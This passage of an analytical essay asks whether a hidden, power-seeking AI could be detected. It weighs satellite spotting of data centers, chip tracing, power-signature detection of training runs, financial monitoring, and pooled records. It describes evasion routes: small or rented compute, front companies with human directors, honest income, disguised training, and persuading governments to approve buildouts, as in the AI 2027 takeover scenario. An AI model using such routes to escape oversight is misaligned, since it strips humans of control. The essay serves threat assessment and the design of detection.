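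The 10-megawatt threshold depends heavily on one test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier to recognize data centers. It found every facility in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many facilities were in the sample, and they list their reliance on a single analysis as a limitation. A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. If the sample had contained 20 large sites, a classifier that misses 14 percent of such sites would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of finding them all (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). None of the reported misses was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Any such test can also include only sites that are already known.

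The threshold could also be too pessimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten write that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. Geophysical sensors, for example, can detect vibrations and sound, and governments already use such methods to find underground construction. But the sensors must be near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

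All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult. They say they have not investigated deliberate hiding enough, and that estimates of what it could achieve are very uncertain. The threshold is therefore least reliable for an AI planning a takeover, because such an AI would want to stay hidden.

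The capacity of a 10-megawatt site also depends on its chips. The November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's database imply that ten megawatts of IT power support about 12,400 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 7,900 at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and about 4,800 at Huawei's Horinger site. At one H100-equivalent per copy, a 10-megawatt site could therefore run about 5,000 to 12,000 copies, compared with the earlier estimate of 10,000.

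The largest data centers would be close to impossible to hide. The Abilene site covers 875 acres and had about 3,000 workers on it in July 2025. Epoch AI argues that a project this large would be substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Another approach is to trace the chips, since a handful of companies make almost all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s would draw about a gigawatt,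 so this limit is far above the size at which satellite pictures would reveal a site.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had found the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, but that figure is out of date. It comes from November 2025, when 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the group had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power. On December 3 it put the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. A small research group using mostly public sources roughly tripled its coverage in about a year, which favors the objection. Much of the computing power it has not located is probably in ordinary data centers that it has not yet examined.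 It gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

Chip counts are too imprecise to reveal a small hidden site. Ten thousand chips are about 0.05 percent of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own TPU chips provide between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range is 1.4 million wide, enough for 140 sites of 10,000 each. The estimates for China also leave out smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated, with great uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, enough for about ten such sites if all were H100s. Public totals can therefore show that no one has secretly acquired a large share of the world's computing power, but they can't account for every cluster of 10,000 chips.

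### Recognizing training from the power supply

Someone who can closely measure a data center's electricity use can learn more than its size. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) describes a way to recognize when a data center is training a model rather than running one for users. During training, thousands of chips work in step, calculating for a moment, then using less power while they exchange results, and repeating this about once a second. The total power therefore rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When a model answers requests from users, the load varies more randomly.

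The rhythm can drift when a chip overheats or a network connection slows down. A detector that looked for a steady rhythm found 98 percent of training runs when there was no drift, but only 23 percent when drift was moderate. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It recognized at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33 percent at one reading a second.

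With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period, a site that never trained anything would set off nearly three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. The researchers therefore also tested a rule that combines evidence from successive periods, and it raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

These results come from simulations, because the researchers had no measurements from a real data center. They based their model of training on published descriptions of how such sites use power, but had to devise the model of ordinary use themselves. Other kinds of computing with a regular cycle also trigger the detector. An operator can disguise a training run, and in the most successful case they tested, 13 percent of runs escaped a full day of monitoring, but the operator needed almost twice as much computing to get the same result.

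Two larger limits of the method matter for the objection. First, the meter has to be at the site, so somebody must already know where the site is and have the authority to install it. Second, an AI that ran thousands of copies of itself to earn money or plan attacks would not need to train anything, so its electricity use might look like that of a company serving customers, which the method treats as innocent.

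### What an outside view leaves out

Even a perfect map of the world's data centers would not show who uses them. Cloud companies rent out much of their computing, and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, so its figures would be the same whoever the customer was.

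An AI on rented or hijacked servers would therefore be almost invisible to these methods. If it used 10 megawatts at Abilene, that would be 1.2 percent of the site's 824 megawatts of IT capacity. The data centers in Epoch AI's database typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so a change of that size would not stand out. The staff who monitor the servers and bill the customers would be most likely to notice.

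Satellites also cannot detect software progress, such as a more efficient way to train a model or a model's improved ability to deceive its developers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such improvements reduce the amount of computing a dangerous system needs. If that amount falls below what fits in a 10-megawatt site, the sites that matter become hard to see, even if observation methods have not gotten worse.

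This gap is central to a dispute about deterrence between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one country dominance through AI. This works only if each side knows roughly how advanced the other's AI is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that rivals cannot reliably know this. Arnold considers chips, electricity and data centers poor guides to what an AI can do, because better methods can produce a strong model with less hardware, and a breakthrough might happen faster than intelligence agencies could detect it. A rival could miss a dangerous project, or mistake a harmless one for a threat and attack it.

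Defenders of deterrence, including Hendrycks, reply that states can draw on more evidence than pictures of buildings. Spies can recruit employees and break into company networks, and a serious attempt at superintelligence would need many people and a lot of computing power. Deterrence can also work without perfect knowledge, because a government may hold back if it thinks there is a good chance that its rival will find out.

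The reply is fairly convincing about rival governments, because people in one country's laboratories know the secret the other wants. It is much less convincing about a quiet takeover. If an AI has deceived its own developers, a spy who reads their messages learns only what the developers believe. Spies might still come across odd payments or server use that the developers had overlooked. Arnold's point about hardware applies even more strongly to an AI that borrows its computing, since there may be no separate project to observe.

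The table below estimates the chance that someone actively searching for unknown data centers identifies a site as one by the end of its first year of operation. It does not cover whether they would also discover that an AI controls the site. The percentages are rough judgements, not measurements. Those for sites that are not deliberately hidden draw on the evidence in the third column. Those for hidden sites are much less certain and rely on Koopmanschap and Barten's view that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

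| Size of site | Outside signs | Measured | Judged chance of notice, no hiding | Judged chance of notice, deliberate hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No test at this size | Under 5% | Close to zero |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Chillers like a hospital's | Clymer's classifier missed all four sites from 0.5 to 3.2 MW | 5–20% | Under 10% |
| 10,000 (10 MW) | Cooling towers beside a small building | The classifier found every site above 10 MW, in a sample of unreported size | 60–90% | 20–60% |
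| 100,000 (100 MW) | Large halls, substations and rows of generators | Pictures tracked construction at Ajman, after the company had announced it | Over 95% | 60–90% |
| 1,000,000 (1 GW) | Hundreds of acres, thousands of builders | Epoch AI has measured several sites near this size, all publicly known | About 99% | Over 95% |

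## Looking for the money

An AI running on rented servers would give satellites nothing new to photograph, but someone would have to pay for the servers. A defender of the objection can therefore argue that a power-seeking AI would cause unusual financial flows, such as unexplained income or large payments to cloud companies from firms with no visible business. For decades, governments have required banks and companies to look for hidden money, so this method of detection has a track record.

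### Who sees a payment

Banks have the heaviest duties. Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), a law firm's investigation of a money-laundering scandal, sets out what European rules require. A bank must establish who each customer is, who ultimately owns or controls a company that opens an account, and what the account is for. It must also keep checking whether the payments fit the customer's known business. If it suspects money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime), it must file a suspicious-activity report with the national financial intelligence unit. The unit decides which reports to pass to the police.

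If company A pays company B, which pays company C, B's bank sees both payments but may not know where A got the money or what C does with it. An AI could put two or three front companies between its customers and its server rental, and no single bank would see the connection. An investigator who could demand records from all the banks might reconstruct it.

Other observers see a narrower range of activity. Auditors can ask a company's bank to confirm a balance, but many countries exempt small private companies from audits. Tax authorities mostly look for people who declare too little income. Stock exchanges and their regulators look for manipulation and insider dealing, but trading very well breaks no rule. Anyone can read a public blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, and follow coins from one address to the next for years. But the ledger doesn't name the owners, and the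 exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money are the companies best placed to match an address to a person.

### The size of the bill

If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, the rent for 10,000 of them for a year is

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = $219 million.

Prices are now higher. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40 percent. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, written for the rental marketplace Akash and updated in November, put most rates for single chips between $2 and $7 an hour, with a widely cited median near $3.39. At the median, renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost $297 million. At the $5.97 per chip-hour that IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gave for Amazon's prepaid blocks, it would cost $523 million. These are advertised prices, and a customer that wanted that many chips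 for a year would negotiate.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers and equipment, or about $297 million every six and a half hours. A bill that size would not stand out in the industry's totals, but it is large for an unknown firm. A new company with no investors and no known product that spent $25 million a month would probably draw questions from its bank and its supplier's credit department. An AI could split the rental among 50 front companies, each paying about half a million dollars a month, but it would have to make all 50 plausible and find people to sign for them.

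A million H100s would cost about $30 billion a year at the median price, more than the roughly $25 billion of annualized revenue that SemiAnalysis reported for Anthropic that spring. An unknown company could not spend that much without investors, lenders and journalists asking where the money came from.

### Wirecard's missing 1.9 billion euros

Wirecard was a German payments company that grew into one of the 30 members of the DAX, the country's main share index. In June 2020 it admitted that 1.9 billion euros it claimed to hold in trust accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist.

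*The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin* (Jakubeit, 2021) traces the first accusation to 2008, when representatives of a shareholders' association said that Wirecard had manipulated its balance sheet. They had also bet on a fall in its share price, which damaged their credibility. The *Financial Times* began a critical series in 2015. After an anonymous report accused the company of fraud in 2016, BaFin, the German financial regulator, investigated possible market manipulation by people who had profited from the fall in the shares. In early 2019 the newspaper reported that a Wirecard accountant in Singapore had used forged contracts. BaFin imposed a two-month ban on betting against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

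The evidence that eventually mattered was simple to check. Three partner companies supposedly brought in more than 90 percent of Wirecard's profits in 2016 and early 2017, but reporters who went looking for them found that one shared an office with a tour bus company in Manila. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for 2009 to 2018 without objection. It did not ask the Philippine banks directly whether the money was there until 2020, after a special audit by its competitor KPMG had failed to verify most of the profits. Wirecard filed for insolvency within two months of KPMG's report. The fraud was recognized twelve years after the first accusation and five years after the newspaper series began.

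Banks had been suspicious too. BayernLB reported Wirecard for suspected money laundering in 2018 and 2019, according to a newspaper report cited in the Bundestag's parliamentary paper *Verdacht der Geldwäsche bei der Wirecard AG*. Before the scandal broke, Germany's financial intelligence unit had received 31 reports that it later sent to the Bavarian police as relevant, but it had forwarded only two of them at the time, according to the Bundesregierung's *Nachfragen zur Rolle der Financial Intelligence Unit beim Wirecard-Skandal* (2021), the German government's answer to questions from members of parliament. The government's defense is that the other 29 met only the wider criteria that analysts adopted after the collapse. The relevant reports were also hard to pick out, because about 1,000 reports were linked to Wirecard in some way, according to DW's *German agency withheld incriminating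 Wirecard warnings*.

The courts have been even slower. A Munich court is due to give its verdict in the criminal case on January 14, 2027, after a four-year trial, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard* (2026).

Wirecard was in some ways easier to expose than an AI would be. It claimed money it did not have, which a single question to a bank could reveal, while an AI renting servers would have real money in its accounts. Wirecard was also a listed company, so investors who suspected fraud could bet against its shares and profit from proving it, which they could not do with a privately owned front company.

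### 200 billion euros through Tallinn

The money at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, was real. In 2007 it bought a Finnish bank whose Estonian subsidiary served thousands of customers living outside Estonia, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet states. Bruun & Hjejle, a firm Danske Bank hired to investigate, found that about 200 billion euros flowed through these customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015. The investigators expected a large part of this total to be suspicious but had no accurate estimate of how much. The firm also advised Danske Bank on other matters, so it did not call its investigation impartial.

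The first warnings came in 2007, within months of the purchase, when Estonia's regulator criticized the subsidiary and the Russian central bank wrote of possible tax evasion and money laundering worth billions of rubles a month. Danish FSA (2019), the Danish regulator's report on its own supervision of the bank, describes how the regulator asked Danske about the Russian warning. The bank's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor replied that there was no problem. The Estonian regulator raised concerns again in 2012, and in 2013 it passed on a Russian list of suspicious customers. Danske offered reassurance both times. The Estonian regulator then checked the listed customers itself and found no significant breaches.

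Also in 2013, a bank that handled the branch's dollar payments ended the relationship over money laundering concerns. Managers in Copenhagen recognized that the controls had failed only in early 2014, after a whistleblower inside the branch wrote to them and internal auditors looked again. The last accounts closed in early 2016. Managers had taken about seven years from the first warning to recognize the failure, and the public learned the full size of the flow after eleven years, in 2018.

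The regulators had largely relied on answers from the organization under suspicion. The Danish FSA concluded that employees in the branch had apparently hidden violations from both the head office and the Estonian regulator for years. Estonian police arrested ten former employees in December 2018. An AI that had recruited a few bank employees, or that did a bank's compliance work itself, could give regulators the same sort of answers.

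An earlier example allowed 18 months for recognizing a trace and agreeing on a response. If recognition alone took seven years, as at Danske, the trace would have to appear by the end of 2026 to be recognized before a point of no return at the end of 2033. But seven years is not a typical delay, because both cases are famous for failures of supervision, and a fraud that a bank stops in its first month doesn't make the news.

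### How much dirty money anyone stops

Figures for crime as a whole avoid that bias, although they are rough. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced in *New Europol report shines light on multi-billion euro underground criminal economy* (2023) that authorities capture less than 2 percent of the estimated yearly proceeds of organized crime. According to Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, estimates of revenue from nine criminal markets ranged from 92 to 188 billion euros, and authorities seized about 4 billion euros, or 2.2 to 4.4 percent. Europol considered even 188 billion an underestimate, which would make the share smaller.

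CND Blog's *CND Thematic Discussions Session 4* (2023) records that an official of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put the worldwide figure at less than 1 percent in October 2023. There is little sign of improvement. Statewatch's *Crime pays well, says Europol report* (2016) reports that European authorities froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1 percent.

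These percentages count only seized money, and police may know about a good deal more that they cannot reach. The share that somebody notices must be higher than 2 percent, but nobody has measured it. Noticing the money has not always stopped it from moving. Danske's Estonian branch itself had filed reports on 653 of its roughly 10,000 foreign customers, and the business continued for years.

### Stolen money and earned money

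All these figures concern criminal money, and an AI might not need any. A theft has a victim who can report the amount and the date, which is why the world knew within weeks that hackers had robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. An AI that writes software or answers customer queries through a front company has contracts, invoices and satisfied clients instead of victims. Money laundering requires proceeds of crime, and this income would not be criminal, so the company could truthfully tell a bank where it came from. The false information would be who controls the company. A human director has a real passport, and the bank's forms would not reveal whether he takes instructions from an AI. The company could also pay its taxes on time, which would have left the auditor in the opening example with no reason to investigate.

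Competition would make it hard for a hidden AI to earn enough to grow quickly. If one copy needs one H100, it covers its rent by doing $3.39 worth of work an hour, less than half the American federal minimum wage. At $10 an hour it could pay for itself and almost two more copies. But if anyone can hire the same model from its developer, customers will pay little more than the cost of running it, which leaves almost no surplus. To grow quickly, the hidden AI would need an advantage that the public version lacks, such as abilities it had concealed from its developers or a willingness to cheat, which would again create victims.

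Some victims do not know they have lost anything. Wirecard deceived its shareholders while its share price rose, and many of them defended the company. AIs that faked their work, as Karnofsky imagined, would steal computing power from their employer without any money changing hands. The objection therefore depends on whether victims check for losses.

Looking for the money works well against an AI that steals large sums from owners who watch their balances, although their complaints do not identify the thief. It also works against anyone who needs tens of billions of dollars a year, even if they earn it honestly. It works poorly against an AI that earns a few hundred million dollars a year and pays its bills. At current prices, that income would rent enough chips to run about 10,000 copies of the AI.

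### Pooling the records

Investigators might find undeclared computing more easily if they treated it the way banks are supposed to treat dirty money, and combined records that separate offices now hold. They could link company registers and ownership records to customs data on servers, building permits, grid connection requests, job advertisements and payments. A shell company importing servers looks ordinary to a customs officer, and so does a warehouse requesting another megawatt to the local utility's staff. An investigator who saw that both belonged to the same unknown owner would have a reason to visit the warehouse.

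The Danske investigation is evidence that this can work. Bruun & Hjejle's team put the branch's customer files, 87 million payments and outside data on one software platform, scored customers against a list of risk indicators, and started with those who matched the most indicators. Within about nine months they had examined some 6,200 customers and judged the vast majority suspicious, nearly ten times as many as the branch had reported in nine years. But they knew which branch to examine, and it was full of suspicious customers. A search across a whole economy would flag far more innocent customers.

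Separate records also did harm in the Wirecard case. The EU securities regulator's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (ESMA, 2020) found that secrecy rules had hindered BaFin and the panel that checked company accounts from exchanging information. Poor coordination inside BaFin also left its accounting team unaware of press reports that had moved the share price. At Danske, regulators in two countries and the bank's head office did receive the Russian central bank's warnings, but for years nobody independently established the facts. Investigators with the authority to inspect sites and question banks themselves would therefore need to follow up on pooled data.

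The proposal would also work better against buyers than renters. Satellites would probably miss a one-megawatt site built by a front entity, but the entity would still need servers and electricity, and buying them leaves records that others could match. A tenant in someone else's data center leaves little more than a contract and a monthly payment, so pooled records would not reveal it unless cloud companies had to report their large customers and establish who controls them.

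## Telling an abnormal buildout from the AI construction boom

Matching records can expose a hidden AI's data center only if it looks different from the legitimate ones companies are building at the same time, and in 2026 those are numerous and often odd. In June, *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), estimated that America's biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing this year, or 2 percent of US output. It put worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion. By October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

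Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Electricity use by all data centers is rising more slowly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 for 2030. In November 2026 the agency projected 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

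### One site among many

The November projection implies growth of

(1,000 − 485) terawatt-hours / 5 years = 103 terawatt-hours a year.

One year's projected growth in data center electricity use equals about 12 gigawatts of extra continuous load. If a front entity opened a 130-megawatt data center, large enough for about 130,000 H100s, it would account for only about 1 percent of that growth, even at full power. To meet the projection, companies would have to open a site of that size every four days.

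The site would not stand out among other AI data centers either. Epoch AI's public register lists 96 of them with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 157 megawatts. What counts as exceptional also changes quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site with 130,000 H100-equivalents would have been the most powerful known AI data center in September 2024, but Colossus 2, owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, now has more than eight times as many.

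The site's size would give even people who knew about it, such as staff at the local utility, no reason to ask who was using it. The boom gives less cover to an AI that has to match its opponents' computing power, because its sites would need to grow as fast as its opponents' sites.

### How often a flagged site is guilty

An investigator who cannot go by size has to look for other oddities, and must then allow for the base rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 data center in 1,000 is illicit. A test flags 90 percent of the illicit sites, but also 10 percent of the normal ones. Among 100,000 sites there are 100 illicit ones, of which the test flags 90. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 normal sites. The chance that a flagged site is illicit is therefore

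90 / (90 + 9,990) ≈ 0.9 percent.

The test still helps, because flagged sites are about nine times as likely to be illicit as sites in general. In a country with 1,000 data centers, inspectors would have to visit about 100 flagged sites for a 90 percent chance of finding the one illicit site. A government could afford that if a visit were enough to show whether a site was illicit. Halting work at every flagged site would cost far more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs the owner of a typical 100-megawatt American data center about $178 million, so the same delay at 100 innocent sites of that size would cost about $18 billion.

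Improving the test's ability to catch illicit sites would hardly change the result. If it caught all of them, the chance that a flagged site was illicit would rise only from 0.9 to 1 percent. Reducing false alarms does much more:

| Share of normal sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is illicit | Innocent sites flagged for each illicit one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1% | 8% | 11 |
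| 0.1% | 47% | About 1 |

Combining tests can reduce false alarms. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, 7.5 percent of the sites that failed both would be illicit. But in practice, oddities tend to occur together. A developer that hides its name behind a shell company will probably also ask local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the second oddity adds little evidence.

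Nobody knows what share of sites are illicit, and it might be zero. Someone who thinks it is 1 in 100,000 will reasonably dismiss a flag that worries someone who thinks it is 1 in 100.

### Honest projects that look guilty

Honest developers are often as secretive as a front entity would be, so treating secrecy as a warning sign would produce many false alarms. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in at least 25 of 31 data center projects surveyed in Virginia. An investigator who treated an NDA as suspicious would flag about 80 percent of honest projects there. Even if every illicit project used an NDA, finding one would raise the chance that a project is illicit in the earlier example only from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

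Officials in Louisiana began signing NDAs with the developer Applied Digital in December 2024, under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". The state announced the project 17 months later, in May 2026, with a 300-megawatt first phase near a town of about 1,000 people. Applied Digital's chief executive explained the NDAs as a precaution against insider trading, since the company's shares trade publicly and an official who knew about an unannounced campus could break the rules without realizing it. Utility Dive points out that developers also want to avoid alerting competitors and local opponents.

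The buyer's identity is often secret too. Quartz (2026) describes shell companies, NDAs, options on land and intermediary buyers as the industry's standard way of acquiring sites. People who would not say who was funding their offer proposed to pay one landowner 35 times the property's 1988 purchase price. Meta negotiated tax breaks for data centers in Fort Worth and El Paso through companies named Winner, LLC and Wurldwide, LLC, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Both companies are registered in Delaware, which does not require companies to disclose their owners. Wisconsin Watch found that officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000, kept Meta's 520-acre, $1 billion project hidden for more than a year.

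A front entity working for an AI could follow the same steps, which would be familiar to local officials. Officials who sign an NDA may learn who the tenant is. One in Pennsylvania told Spotlight PA (2026) that the only confidential fact he learned was that Amazon would use the site. But Amazon sells computing to other companies, as the AI Now Institute notes.

The financing can look just as strange. Meta has committed to pay 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Arrangements like this can keep much of a project's cost and debt off the tenant's balance sheet. Fitzgerald, who tracks these companies' spending every quarter, wrote that he did not know whether Meta's 20 percent would appear in its reported capital spending. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September,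 several times what it will invest this year. Companies use unusual financing because they are running short of cash. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. An investigator who saw an unfamiliar company borrowing heavily to build for an unnamed tenant would be looking at a common type of deal.

Requests to connect to the electricity grid are an even less reliable sign. Developers often apply in several places for a single data center, and some apply without money or land. Texas had 474 gigawatts of data center requests by September (Stanciuc 2026, *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*), while the state's record demand from all customers is about 85 gigawatts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros 2026) classes 311 gigawatts of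 an earlier total of more than 410 as phantom demand. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had designed its process for 40 to 50 large projects, but The Texas Tribune reports that it received 225 new requests in 2025. A fake application for 130 megawatts would be less than 0.03 percent of the September total.

To discourage speculative requests, a 2025 Texas law makes large customers pay a $100,000 fee and disclose duplicate applications within the state (Friedman, *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*). Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed after the law took effect. The fee would do little to deter an AI that could afford a data center.

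A site that falls behind schedule, or whose owner's statements do not match satellite images, could also arouse suspicion. A front entity might claim that a hall was empty when machines were already running in it. But delays are so common that they are weak evidence. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to companies announcing more than they will build. Knuhtsen and colleagues think such estimates exaggerate the problem by counting speculative projects. Their own forecast of what the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. They still describe many real delays. In New Jersey, a developer planned to deliver its first 50 megawatts in four months and took 10 or 11. An executive said in September 2025 that the building was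 nearly ready, but a satellite image from mid-December showed workers still installing the second half of its cooling units.

The two sides of this dispute also disagree about how much is under construction. According to Latitude Media, the research firm Sightline Climate found about 5 gigawatts under construction worldwide, out of at least 16 planned for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that two of the largest American companies alone have more than that under construction, not counting the sites other firms are building for them. If specialists with satellite images disagree by several gigawatts, an extra 130 megawatts would not show up as a discrepancy.

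Governments also build unusual sites that outsiders cannot investigate. Since mid-2024, China has been building a complex on 1,500 acres about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. US intelligence officials told the *Financial Times* that it would be a military command center ten times the size of the Pentagon, according to NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon*. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* describes about 100 cranes, underground buildings with connecting tunnels, closed hiking trails, signs forbidding drones and photographs, and no visible military presence. An AI's protected headquarters might look much the same. The military explanation is far more likely, because governments have built many command bunkers and no AI is known to have built one. Observers found the site quickly despite the secrecy, but pictures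 alone could not have shown its purpose.

### A buildout that people approve

All this assumes that a dangerous buildout has to be disguised. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the AI builds openly because governments and companies want what it is building, and this is a stronger reply to the objection.

In the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 secretly aligned to itself, persuades the US military in 2028 that China is developing terrifying weapons. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones, where the AI plans production and officials waive regulations. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Workers displaced by AI move to the zones for high pay and build factories, following the AI's instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a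 month and use most of their new capacity to build more. In 2029 governments allow more zones around the world.

These factories can be found without a satellite analyst, and nobody has reason to be surprised by them. They would appear in every takeover, but also in every prosperous future with trustworthy AI. By the earlier calculation, if both futures produce robot factories equally often, someone who puts the chance of takeover at 1 in 1,000 should keep that estimate after seeing the factories.

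Kokotajlo defended this part of the scenario in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said robots would be useful to an AI planning a takeover, but also for making money, fixing roads and competing with China, so people would build them regardless of what the AI wanted. He expected a company with superintelligent AI to buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make robots. At first it would pay millions of people to work in the zones, including people with no construction experience. Investors who had already made enormous profits from the AI would be eager to fund this.

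Kokotajlo based his estimate of the speed on the American economy's conversion to war production in the 1940s, which he guessed superintelligent managers could do about five times faster. He reasoned that the best industrialists already build much faster than their competitors, so human managers are probably nowhere near the limit. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, objected that lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology often delay profitable changes. Kokotajlo agreed that they would slow things enormously, and said this was why the transformation takes a whole year in the scenario. The wartime comparison is reasonable evidence of how fast a country can convert its factories once it has decided to, but weaker evidence that a country at peace would decide to. Kokotajlo argues that it would because of rivalry with China and the money to be made.

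In the scenario, the zones also appear too late to serve as a warning. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the zones appear only in 2028. At the end of 2027, people see fast economic growth and excellent new apps. A few critics say that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial. Researchers inside the company had faced a similar problem with Agent-4. Their probes of its internal activity suggested that it was thinking about deception and takeover, but the probes were known to raise false alarms, so all of these alarms might have been false.

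Governments are trying to speed up construction for ordinary commercial and strategic reasons. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 24 months after approval to start running in the United States and 42 months in Germany. They recommend faster reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. They want democracies to build a larger share of the world's AI infrastructure without speeding up the buildout overall. Faster reviews would give the local officials Lee describes less time to ask what a plant is for, but governments could make disclosure a condition of the faster review.

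An approved buildout, unlike a secret one, can fail because people withdraw their consent. The AI has to persuade the public and keep it persuaded until people can no longer stop the buildout. *AI 2027* makes this plausible by giving Agent-5 the trust of senior officials before the first zone opens. Without that trust, the zones would be an unusually visible target for opponents.

### More people watching

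A defender of the objection can answer that the boom that hides an illicit site also funds people to look for it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* covers Epoch AI's analysts, and others do similar work for profit. Knuhtsen and colleagues sell their forecasts to investors and technology companies, review each site dozens of times a year, and use software trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images. Journalists at Hunterbrook Media, which has an affiliated investment firm, traced the Delaware company behind a $1 billion project in Ohio to Meta.

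Neighbors can be just as persistent, as they were about the turbines at Colossus. Mason McCallister, a realtor in Bells, Texas, saw survey markers on a property near his home and suspected a data center. Local officials told him they knew nothing about it. He searched land records, mapped the companies signing contracts around him, and found that the applicant for a power plant permit shared an address with Black Mountain, an energy and digital infrastructure company. After months of searching, he drove 100 miles to question its chief executive, who confirmed that the company was exploring a data center there. He learned this before construction, when satellite images would have shown only farmland. One Texas Facebook group opposing data centers has more than 35,000 members.

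State governments have responded to the pressure. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the Texas grid. Projects that did not disclose their ownership and finances, among other things, could lose access (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Pennsylvania's governor barred the agencies he oversees from signing NDAs on data center projects, and Microsoft said it would stop using them.

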